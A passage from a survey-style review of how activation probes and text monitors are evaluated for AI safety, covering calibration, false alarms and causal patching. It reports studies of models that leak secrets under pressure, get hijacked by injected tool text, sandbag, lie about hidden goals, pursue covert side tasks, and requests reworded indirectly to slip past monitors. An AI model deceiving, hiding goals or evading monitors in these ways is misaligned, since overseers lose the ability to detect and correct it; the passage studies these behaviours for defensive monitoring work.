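Gao lists eight things that a claim about an alarm must specify. The first four are the target, the moment at which the monitor reads the score, the calibration data and rule, and the costs. The developer must also state what information a rival monitor without access to activations could have used, which rival the probe has to beat, and the unit for counting alarms, such as a response or a whole task. Finally, the claim must specify which cases count as the same, so that near-copies don't end up in both the training and test data. In one published dataset that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training set.

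An experiment with two AI agents shows how much the wording of a claim matters. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) gave one agent a secret, such as a software access token, and told it never to reveal the secret. A second agent asked for it over up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times before giving in. Before each output, a linear probe read the first agent's activations at the end of its input.

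On test episodes with Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%. A call is one request to the model, ending in a reply or the use of a tool. The probe also flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never leaked. The 82% figure is uncertain because there were only 38 leaking calls. A standard 95% interval, treating the calls as independent, runs from about 67% to 91%.

The evidence supports the claim that the probe detects when an agent is about to disclose the secret, but not that it detects when an agent is about to break a rule. When Raghav allowed the agent to share the secret, the probe still flagged nearly every disclosure the agent made just after reading it.

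The probe also gives little advance warning. On the development episodes, its AUROC was 0.96 for predicting whether the current call would leak and 0.75 for the next call. For whether the episode would ever leak, it was 0.53, barely better than guessing. An operator could use the probe to hold a message before it goes out, but not to identify a vulnerable agent several rounds ahead.

### Alarms per call and per episode

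An agent may make dozens of calls during one task, and each gives the monitor another chance to raise a false alarm. If each harmless call has a probability *p* of triggering one, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, this is 40% for ten calls and 64% for twenty.

Raghav set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, in which the second agent never asked for the secret. When the second agent did ask but the first never leaked the secret, episodes had a median of 23 scored calls. If flags had occurred independently at that 5% rate, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one alarm. Only 59% did, because flags tended to cluster in the same episodes.

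The per-call rate is a fair estimate of the workload if a flag sends one call to a reviewer. But if a flag shuts the agent down, the operator would stop 59% of the agents that had resisted the pressure.

Of the calls the probe flagged, 24% were real leaks. This looks much better than the 0.94% in the earlier example, mainly because leaks were common in the experiment, at about 2% of scored calls. With one leak per 10,000 calls and the same recall and false-positive rate, only about one alarm in 670 would be real.

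Raghav also tried a stricter threshold, at which about 5% of non-leaking episodes contained a flag. At that threshold, the monitor caught only 10 of the 38 leaking episodes (26%). Even that may be optimistic, because Raghav chose the threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the training episodes to flag 5% of non-leaking episodes flagged 29% of them in the test set.

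### Calibrating over a whole sequence

A developer can instead set the threshold for whole sequences from the start. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a monitor that scores a model's output at every step and raises an alarm the first time a score crosses a fixed threshold. Whether a harmless sequence causes a false alarm depends only on its most suspicious score. The developer therefore collects *n* sequences that people or a trusted process have labelled harmless and uses the most suspicious score from each to choose the threshold.

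The simpler of their two methods is called conformal risk control. If a threshold flags *k* of the *n* harmless sequences, the developer may use it as long as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The extra 1 allows for the next sequence, which nobody has seen yet, by counting it as a false alarm. With 100 harmless sequences and a 5% limit, *k* can be at most 4.

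The first method keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, but the rate could exceed the limit with any particular set. The second method sets a more cautious threshold, so that the limit holds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. Gao uses a rule of this kind, which for a 5% limit allows at most one of 100 harmless cases to score above the threshold.

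Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics solutions and harmful conversations, using scores from separate classifier models rather than activations. False-alarm rates stayed within the limits, but recall depended on the classifier. Recall was close to 100% on a dataset the classifier was specially trained for, but stayed below 80% when a general-purpose safety classifier scored conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers.

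Both methods assume that the calibration and future data are exchangeable, which roughly means that a future sequence could just as well have been one of the calibration sequences. New users, an updated model or an attacker who learns to avoid the monitor could break this assumption.

Gao found a failure of this kind on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text returned by a tool tries to hijack an agent. A probe read activations from Qwen2.5-7B just after the model received the malicious text, and predicted whether the model would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the probe flagged any of the safe attempts. Using 100 calibration cases, Gao chose a threshold that should have kept the false alarm rate below 9% with 95% confidence. On the test set, the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had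 come from the same distribution, the chance of a rate this high would have been less than 0.2%.

A monitor can also meet an overall limit on false alarms while having a much higher rate in one part of the traffic. For a text-based monitor in the same study, the false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving Slack. With only two false alarms, the exact percentages mean little, but a business that used the agent mainly for Slack would want to measure the rate there before relying on the overall figure.

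### Better rankings and worse decisions

Another of Gao's AgentDojo probes averaged activations over the whole request. Its AUROC across individual attempts was 0.92, but at the threshold calibrated for 5% false alarms, it raised no false alarms and caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at its alarm threshold. Suppose 6 of 100 harmless cases score higher than every harmful case, and the other 94 score lower than all of them. AUROC is 0.94. But any threshold low enough to catch a single harmful case also flags at least 6% of the harmless ones, so a monitor with a 5% false-positive limit catches nothing. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless cases, while recall under a strict limit depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores.

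Gao's result does not show that activation monitors generally fail, because it comes from one small model and one type of attack, and its 38 positive cases fell short of Gao's minimum of 40. On two other datasets, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised recall at the 5% threshold, from 38% to 64% on one and from 61% to 72% on the other.

A monitor can also rank cases well and still direct attention to the wrong ones. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) tests this with requests to a workspace assistant, half of which exceed the user's permissions. The system can block the 10% of requests with the highest scores and send the next 10% for review. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly (AUROC 1.000). Multiplying its scores by the severity of the requested operation lowered AUROC to 0.954 but reduced the average loss from 3.33 to 2.16. Allowing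 every request gives an average loss of 5.01.

The lower AUROC accompanied better decisions because half of the requests were violations and the system could act on only a fifth of all requests. It had to let many violations through, so how it ranked them mattered. An unauthorised deletion does more damage than an unauthorised read, but the original probe's ranking did not reflect this.

The probe's scores were also higher for some groups of requests than for others, even though it separated permitted from forbidden requests perfectly within each group. With a single threshold for all groups, 63% of the interventions were on deletion requests in a familiar format and 18% were on deletion requests in an unfamiliar one, although the test contained equal numbers of each.

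In Erramilli's other safety task, auditors could check 2% of a set of computer programs, some of which had hidden backdoors. When half the programs had backdoors, two activation probes on Qwen2.5-7B and a text classifier all looked perfect, because every program they selected for audit had one. Erramilli then resampled the data so that only 1% of programs had backdoors. On average, the two probes missed 2.7 and 3.9 backdoors, and the text classifier missed 9.1.

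The best detector also changed when attacks were rare. On Qwen3.5-9B, asking the model for a suspicion score gave an AUROC of 0.876, slightly above the text classifier's 0.868. At the 1% attack rate, however, the prompted model missed 12.2 backdoors on average, compared with 9.1 for the classifier. There was a similar but less certain reversal on Gemma-2-9B between a prompted model and a probe on sparse-autoencoder features. The attacks in these tests did not adapt to the monitor, so the results provide little evidence about an attacker who knows what the monitor reads.

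### Putting a price on the threshold

An operator who can estimate the cost of each kind of error can choose a threshold by comparing total costs. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, does this for a hypothetical customer-service system that sometimes addresses a draft reply to the wrong person. The assumed costs are $50 for each error that reaches a customer and $0.42 for a senior agent to spend about 30 seconds checking a correct draft. If 2% of drafts contain such an error, the expected cost per 1,000 queries is

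1,000 × [0.02 × (1 − recall) × $50 + 0.98 × false-positive rate × $0.42]

Without a monitor, this cost is $1,000. Munigety tried a range of thresholds on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model. The cheapest threshold cost $8.96, with 99% recall and a false-positive rate that rounded to zero.

The method is more useful than the $8.96 figure, because Munigety assumed the costs and the error rate. Munigety also calibrated the features on prompts in which a given name was either the recipient's or absent. This tests whether a feature recognises a name, which is much easier than noticing that a draft contains the wrong name. In a related test, the false-positive rate rose from 1% on familiar prompts to 4% on prompts with a new sentence structure, while AUROC stayed at 1.00.

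At the same prices, catching the 95 harmful responses in the earlier example of a million responses would save $4,750, at $50 each. Checking the 9,999 false alarms would cost about $4,200, at $0.42 each. The monitor would just about pay for itself, even though fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. If each check took a minute instead of 30 seconds, the false alarms would cost about $8,400 and the operator would lose money.

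## Testing whether the readout knows more than the text shows

A readout's alarm can be worth its cost and still be redundant if a monitor that reads only the transcript would have raised it too. A text monitor is usually easier to run, and a person can check its results against the transcript. A readout should therefore catch cases that a text monitor misses, or catch the same cases at a lower cost.

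"More than the text shows" needs a careful definition, because a model computes every activation from the text so far and its weights, the numbers set by training. A readout can therefore beat a text monitor for any of three reasons. The operator may have withheld part of the text from the monitor, such as the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions. The monitor may be worse than the model at interpreting the text. Or the information may be in the weights, as when training has given a model a goal that never appears in its text. Only information in the weights is unavailable to every text monitor, however capable.

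### A fair text rival

The cheapest rival is a classifier trained on word counts. A common version, TF-IDF, weights each word by how often it occurs in a text and how rare it is in the others:

weight = occurrences in this text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word)

In a set of 1,000 prompts, a word that occurs in all of them gets a weight of 0, while one occurrence of "malware" gets about 4.6 if only ten prompts contain the word. A classifier with the same form as a linear probe then learns from these weights instead of from activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it is more accurate than both this text classifier and always guessing the most common label.

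Many probes would pass this test only narrowly. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tested probes for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. On responses from Gemma-3-12B, word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the probe added only 0.01 to 0.03. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe added 0.03 to 0.08. Gemma's sycophantic answers were easier to recognise from their wording, so without the word-count baseline, the Gemma probe would have looked like the better detector of sycophancy.

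Beating a word counter is also weak evidence that a probe detects more than the text shows. The probe may do better only because a large model's activations capture sentence meaning that word counts miss. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether activations predict later events in a story, uses a stronger comparison. The researchers gave the text predictor a 3,072-number embedding of the text from a separate model, and used the same stories and fitting procedure for both predictors. The text ended at the exact character where they took the activation. They counted the result in the probe's favor only if it beat two such text predictors by a statistically significant margin, and they caution that even this would not prove the information was missing from the text.

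The cut-off matters because the text grows as the model writes. *Why2Speak* (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would decide to intervene. Before the model reasoned, the probes were only modestly better than a word-count classifier trained on the prompt. After it reasoned, they were much better, but the classifier still had only the prompt. The improvement shows that the decision took shape during the reasoning, but not that the activations held anything the written reasoning lacked.

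A developer should also test a prompted model, which reads the transcript and returns a suspicion score. It can follow an argument that a word counter would miss, though it takes more compute. The developer should set every competing method's threshold on the same harmless cases and at the same false-positive rate, because a method that ranks cases better may still not give a usable alarm. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with text classifiers on XSTest, a benchmark that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Probes on four models scored AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, and the best text classifier scored 0.728. On a second benchmark the probes' lead shrank, with AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840 against 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the second benchmark's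 harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

### When the text gives the answer away

Researchers often produce the behaviour they want to detect by asking for it. For example, they write a system prompt that tells the model to do badly on a test, and the model repeats the plan in its chain of thought. A probe can then score well by detecting the instruction, a problem called textual leakage. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures the effect of this leakage on probes for sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in system prompts and chains of thought, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. Evaluators of text monitors routinely filter tokens this way.

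Filtering out the tokens that reveal a behaviour is an imperfect control. If researchers hide these tokens from the probe but leave them in the model's input, attention can carry their content into later activations. If they also delete the tokens from the input, the model may behave differently. A cleaner test uses model organisms that show the behaviour without ever stating it. On such organisms, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports an AUROC of 0.51 for sandbagging, which is about chance, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. For bias, the AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.74.

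One explanation is that the probe had only ever detected the instruction, and another is that the model organism represented nothing for it to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to give wrong answers might do so without representing the right answer or any intention to hide it. An operator would miss the sandbagging either way, but better training data for the probe would help only if the organism represents what it is doing.

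Single words can leak the label too. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after researchers removed highly predictive words. Guessing would give about 0.5. Below 0.10, a probe ranks a harmless prompt above a malicious one in more than 90% of pairs, so the altered prompts still contained a strong signal, but it was reversed. Removing the words may have created some of that signal. Comparing malicious and harmless prompts with the same vocabulary is a better check. The researchers also did this and found further weaknesses in standard probes. In a small pilot, training on such pairs made a probe considerably more robust.

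A probe for test awareness may also be responding to layout, because benchmark questions tend to have a recognisable format. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied format and context separately, and found that the probes responded overwhelmingly to benchmark-style formatting and did not generalise to free-form prompts. The J-lens audit cases raise a similar doubt, since "fake" sometimes appeared while the model was processing text that a careful reader might also have found suspicious.

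### Three probes that did not predict the action

A readout would be especially valuable if it could detect a harmful action before the model took it. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, 2026) tested whether readouts can do this, using three methods on three models. Each method looked successful until the paper applied a stricter check.

Researchers took the direction that separated the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct from those of the original model. Scores along this direction told the two versions apart with an AUROC of 1.000, but an operator already knows which version is running. The score never crossed the alarm threshold in 143 contexts audited just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe reply that the researchers had begun for it. If those 342 cases were independent, a true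 recall above about 0.9% would be very unlikely.

Probes reading the last token of such unsafe openings on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identified the prompt's topic almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common outcome. When Fomin and colleagues trained a probe on one topic and tested it on another, it gave no improvement in five of the six pairings. If a model misbehaves more often on some topics than on others, a probe that detects the topic will appear to predict behaviour until it is tested on a new topic.

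The Gemma-3-27B-IT experiment used directions for emotions in a scenario where the model could commit blackmail. The emotion scores made sense as descriptions of the scene. The researchers then compared two versions of the scenario that began with the same text. The activations were indistinguishable up to the first difference, as they must be, because an activation depends only on the text up to that point. An emotion score from the shared opening therefore cannot be used to predict which version follows. Pushing the activations along the emotion directions also looked less significant next to pushing them along directions for cats, weather, sports and geography.

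These results are narrow, as Fomin and colleagues acknowledge, because they cover only one method per model. They still show that a readout can have a perfect AUROC without providing useful information.

### Recall on the requests a model would answer

A monitor that screens users' requests prevents little harm by flagging a request that the model would have refused anyway. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) therefore measured recall separately on the requests a model answered and those it refused.

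Karne took 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks and prepared blunt, direct and indirect wordings of each, keeping the aim the same. Karne gave Gemma-4-31B-IT eight attempts at each version and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt versions, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

An indirect request might simply be a milder one. Karne checked this by grading the answers as responses to the original, blunt request. The model refused 344 blunt requests but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these, two automated graders both judged at least one answer harmful.

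Four of the seven monitors read only the text, two are probes on Gemma's activations, and one, Latent Guard, compares an activation with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat prompts. Recall below is for the indirect versions, and the last column shows how many of the 344 requests got past the monitor in a version the model answered.

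| Monitor | Input | Recall, refused requests | Recall, answered requests | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | text | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | text | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | text | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | activations | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | activations | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | activations | 66% | 24% | 261 |

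The activation monitors caught more of the refused requests than any text monitor, but fewer of the answered ones than three of the four. A benchmark made up mostly of requests that the model refuses would therefore favour the wrong monitors. The usual recall figure mixes the two groups:

overall recall = share refused × recall on refused + share answered × recall on answered

The linear probe's overall recall on indirect requests was 0.474 × 0.67 + 0.526 × 0.21, or about 43%. On the blunt versions, 635 of which the model refused, the probe's overall recall was 94%.

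This appears to happen because both the model and the monitors treat explicit wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured how strongly Gemma's activations pointed in a "harmful" direction, in standard deviations above the average harmless prompt. Refused requests averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the wording, and answered ones between 1.2 and 1.5. Latent Guard's threshold was 2.1. Gemma answers the requests it represents as less harmful, and a monitor built on the same representation also underestimates their harm.

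The text monitors have a similar weakness. Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's activations on blunt and indirect requests, then added it to the guard's activations as it processed indirect requests that Gemma had answered. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text had not changed. Adding a difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while adding a random vector had no effect. Karne tested only one guard, but the result is direct evidence that bluntness alone can change a verdict.

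Adding a probe to a text monitor helped little because the two mostly missed the same requests. With the total false-positive rate held at 1%, no pair of monitors did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when either one could flag a request. Averaging two monitors' scores beat it for only one of 21 pairs.

Training helped more. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, its recall on answered indirect requests in the held-out test rose from 24% to 98%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced that rate to 1.1%, and recall was still 89%. Karne did not retrain the activation monitors, so they may have more room to improve than the table suggests.

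Flagging refused requests can help an operator identify a user who keeps trying. But an operator who wants to stop harmful answers needs to know the recall on answered requests. Karne's method of measuring it requires only repeated samples from the model and a judge to label them.

### Predicting an unsafe answer from the reasoning

The best early evidence favoring readouts over text comes from models that reason before they answer. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Developers had fine-tuned these models for reasoning without further safety training, and the models refused some requests as a result but complied with others. Monitors had to predict from the request and the chain of thought whether the model would refuse or comply.

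The text was often misleading. In one example, a model wrote that the request was illegal and that it should not respond, then answered anyway. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the reasoning did better than the text monitors. Chan and colleagues compared them by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

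The positive class was safe answers, the rarer outcome in most of the tests. On the smallest s1.1 model, which has 7 billion parameters, the probe's F1 on three benchmarks was 69, 71 and 74 out of 100. ModernBERT, a text classifier fine-tuned for the task, scored 44, 32 and 65, and GPT-4.1-nano scored 52, 51 and 55. In a smaller test with 100 training examples and 60 test cases, the probe also beat GPT-4.1 and a group of computer science graduate students. The students who studied the training examples did worse than those who hadn't seen them, apparently because they picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

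The probe's advantage is less clear when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which does not depend on a single threshold. Chan and colleagues report that a text classifier for harmful content beat the probe on this measure on two of the five models, by 53.2 to 52.7 and by 61.1 to 54.2. On those models, some of the probe's lead in F1 may come from a better-placed threshold.

The probe also worked before the reasoning was complete. To label partial reasoning, the researchers cut each chain of thought off after every sentence and had the model answer from there. After 20 sentences, the probe could predict the safety of an answer that came up to 50 sentences later, though with lower accuracy. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. Random guessing would score 27 on this benchmark, so a good part of the prediction came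 from the request alone. The researchers suggest that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning.

### Probes trained on many kinds of falsehood

Most of the probes so far were trained on small or narrow datasets. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that the model had reason to know was false. In many transcripts, a user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the model replies "Yes" or "No". Each reply occurs after both honest and dishonest answers, so the final word does not reveal the label.

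They trained four kinds of probe on nine open-weight models: five sizes of Qwen3.5, three of Nemotron-3, and Kimi K3. The simplest kind averages linear probes from several layers. The two most elaborate, called axial and EFC, combine information across layers and tokens.

In the main tests, each model worked as an agent with tools. In some runs, the researchers gave it a hidden side task alongside the user's task, and the probe had to flag the steps from the start of the side task onwards. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and inserted the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn. The score was the difference between the probe's outputs for the two answers.

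The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 98.0% on the BashArena tasks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best text monitors. At a 1% false-positive rate, the gap was much larger on the biggest Qwen model, where the EFC probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the side-task steps than Kimi K3 did as a text monitor. Hollinsworth and colleagues set every detector's threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that a threshold chosen in advance would work as well.

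The text monitors were not given the agent's reasoning or its system prompt. The agent had been instructed to carry out the side task, and its activations could reflect that instruction. Steps before the side task began counted as harmless, so the probe was not simply detecting the instruction. But information about the side task makes it much easier to recognise which actions belong to it. For Qwen and Nemotron, the researchers removed the earlier reasoning before taking activations, so the probes could not have drawn on that text. For Kimi K3, they kept it, which gave the probes text that the monitors lacked.

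The other handicap was that commercial providers blocked some requests to their models. If a block counted as an alarm, Claude Opus 5.5 had no usable 1% threshold on two of the agents, because the provider's filters blocked too many requests to score harmless steps. Under the same rule, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more side-task steps than any probe when Kimi K3 was the agent. The result therefore supports probes over open-weight monitors that see only actions, but it doesn't establish how probes compare with a strong monitor that can read everything.

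### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that no reader could identify from the visible answer. In the clearest case, two model organisms both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one has it. With the chain of thought removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a text monitor has no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. The axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%.

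Two models with different weights will have different activations whether or not either is lying, which is how the Qwen direction in the study by Fomin and colleagues scored a perfect 1.000. This is less of a concern here because the probe was trained on general falsehoods, not on a comparison of the two organisms. In a second test, which also kept the model fixed, the researchers asked each of eight organisms about its own hidden goal and about goals it did not have. AUROC was 90.4% to 99.7% for five organisms, 81% and 83% for two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 63% for one that deliberately underperformed in mathematics.

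A much simpler method did about as well. The researchers compared the probability the model gave to admitting the lie with the probability it gave to denying it. Across the eight organisms, this self-report had a median AUROC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the axial probe. The model contained information that a text monitor could not have detected, but reading it did not require a probe. In the agent tests, however, the best probes beat self-report.

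The term "unverbalised" also needs qualification, because the model had written down its deception in every case. For these organisms, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged, then removed the chain of thought and tested the probe. The experiment shows that a probe can detect lies without that text, which would matter if future models stopped writing it. It does not show that the probe catches lies that a reader of the full reasoning would miss.

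In another test, models developed in China answered politically sensitive questions. All four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. But a Claude model produced the labels by reading the answers, so a text monitor with the right knowledge could also do this task. The probe is therefore useful only to an operator whose available text monitors all share the same censorship.

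### Why the findings differ

The studies by Hollinsworth and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because seven of the eight organisms Hollinsworth and colleagues used came from the earlier Cooney study. Cooney and colleagues had tested detectors on 31 models told to lie and 13 organisms trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. The detectors' median scores were 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On the trained organisms, two earlier designs fell to 0.52 and 0.50, and the researchers' new probe fell to 0.65. A model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected organisms whose beliefs showed in their reasoning.

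Larger and more varied training data is one likely reason for the later success. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that, for the three biggest models, performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at 153,000 training examples. The way they scored answers and selected clear lies may also have helped. The measures also differ, and a badly placed threshold lowers balanced accuracy but not AUROC.

Cooney and colleagues repeated the prominent Llama-3.3-70B deception study and found a discrepancy in the released code that set the threshold. They say the study reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. After they corrected the discrepancy, recall was 73.2%.

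The choice of labels probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Karne trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, a task for which blunt wording is a useful shortcut. Every request in the study by Chan and colleagues was harmful, so a probe had to find something other than harm that distinguished the requests the model would answer. The follow-up questions in the falsehood dataset serve a similar purpose, because the same reply appears under both labels. Karne's retrained guard supports this explanation. When only the harmful training requests had indirect wording, the guard began to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm, and it largely stopped doing so once harmless requests had the same range of wording.

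Model size matters too, though it can't be the whole explanation. The falsehood probes did far worse on the smallest model in each family. But Chan and colleagues had good results on a model with 7 billion parameters, and one of the failures Fomin and colleagues report was on a model with 32 billion.

A larger dataset is unlikely to help if the model does not represent the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers, hide this goal from them, and behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of the model's lies when it denied the goal to business customers, at a 2% false-positive rate, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal when it is talking to free users. An auditor who tested only the free version would have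 found nothing, although the weights were the same. Gemma's answers to indirect requests may be similar, since its activations registered little harm. A separate model that reads the text has an advantage on those requests because it does not rely on Gemma's assessment of harm.

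## Testing whether the model uses what the readout shows

A readout can outperform every text monitor and still show information that the model doesn't use to answer. In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B whether a passage contained a question mark, which the model can answer without knowing the passage's language. A probe on the model's activations still picked the right language out of 20 in 57.5% of cases, compared with 9% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

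An interchange intervention, or patch, tests whether a model uses the information a readout shows, but the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts, site and comparison.

### The procedure on the spider question

1. Write two prompts that differ in one intermediate fact. "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" leads to a spider and the answer 8. Changing "spins webs" to "builds anthills" leads to an ant and the answer 6. Keep only pairs that the model answers correctly.
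2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activations.
3. Choose a site, meaning a layer and one or more token positions. An obvious first choice is the final word, "is", at a layer where the J-lens shows "spider".
4. Write down the predicted answer. If the activation at that site tells the rest of the model which animal is meant, the web prompt should now give 6.
5. Run the web prompt again, replace the activation at the site with the one from the anthill run (the donor), and let the model finish.
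6. Repeat this over many pairs, count how often the predicted answer appears, and compare the count with matched controls.

Anthropic's spider-to-ant swap changed only two J-lens directions. A full patch replaces the whole activation, so it doesn't depend on the J-lens having found the right directions. But it also carries over every other difference between the two runs.

Predicting the answer in advance matters because almost any large change to an activation can make a model answer wrongly. Even the predicted answer can appear by luck. Suppose the possible answers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and that after patching 100 pairs the model answers 6 in 45 of them, 8 in 40, 4 in nine and 2 in six. Mazaheri's measure subtracts the average share of the other wrong answers:

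effect = 45% − (9% + 6%) / 2 = 37.5 percentage points

If the patch had broken the model and left it guessing, each answer would appear 25% of the time and the effect would be zero. Comparing the patched model with the unpatched one, which never answered 6, would instead show a 25-point effect from guessing alone. This kind of comparison produced six false positives in one of Mazaheri's runs.

The spider pair has another weakness. By the final word of the anthill prompt, the model may already have computed its answer, so the patch could be copying "6" instead of "ant". Mazaheri's main experiment addresses this by giving each prompt its own lookup table. One prompt contains a table that matches Finnish to W, Japanese to K, Swedish to V and Turkish to Z. It then gives a passage in Japanese and asks for the symbol that matches the passage's language. The donor prompt might have a Swedish passage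 and a different table. If the patch carries "Swedish", the model should answer V. Since V appears nowhere in the donor prompt, the model has to look it up in the original table after the patch.

In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, patching the last few tokens had no detectable effect up to layer 33 across 150 pairs. The effect was 11 points at layer 36, and between 23 and 40 points from layer 39 to layer 45, depending on the layer and on how Mazaheri paired the prompts. At deeper layers the predicted letter still appeared, but the model gave its original answer so rarely (19% of the time at layer 48) that Mazaheri suspects the patch was replacing all of the late computation. This is a cautious reading, since a completely successful patch would also reduce the original answer to 0%.

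The model may still use the language at early layers, even though patching it there failed. When Mazaheri inserted a donor's language at layer 33, no trace of it remained in later layers. The original passage was still in the prompt, so the model most likely read it again and recovered the original language, though Mazaheri did not test this. A patch on the spider question could fail in the same way, because the model could still read the words "spins webs" in the prompt.

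The pairing of prompts can also change the result. On a second task, which required the model to track objects as they changed places, Mazaheri tested 42 components under four random pairings. Between 15 and 23 components had significant effects under each pairing, but only 14 did under all four. Most of the components whose significance varied were attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer's attention mechanism. A claim that a particular head matters therefore needs evidence from more than one pairing.

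### Patching steps that the model wrote down

The same procedure can test a written chain of thought. If a model writes "Step 1: spider" and then answers 8, the written step may have determined the answer, or the model may have reached 8 by another route.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested this on lookup puzzles of two to six steps, using invented words so the model could not answer from memory. Each prompt listed facts of the form "The r of X is Y" and asked the model to write out every intermediate item. For each step, they made a second version of the puzzle in which that step led to a different item, and worked out the resulting final answer. They then patched the activations at the tokens where the model had stated the step, let it continue writing, and counted a flip only if it reached the exact answer they had worked out.

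For Qwen3-4B, the results at layer 8 of 36, their main layer, and for the controls were as follows:

| What they patched | Share of flips |
|---|---|
| The stated step | 76.9% |
| A random position outside the step | 11.3% |
| The underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| A position after the answer | 0% |
| The stated step, with an item from an unrelated puzzle | 1–15% |

In the last row, a flip means the model answered with the unrelated item. The random-position row shows how often the donor's activations produce the predicted answer when the patch is at a random position. The third row is an estimate of the most any patch could achieve, because it changes the fact before the model has written anything. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say that stated steps reach about 96% of this maximum, but 76.9 divided by 83 is closer to 93%.

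Researchers more often test written reasoning by editing the text of a step and letting the model continue. On the same puzzles, this changed the answer as predicted 88.2% of the time. The gap was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20 points for two-step puzzles and about 7 for six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the model relies on its stated steps.

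The gap could also arise because patching understates the effect. An edit replaces the word at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The true figure may well lie between the two.

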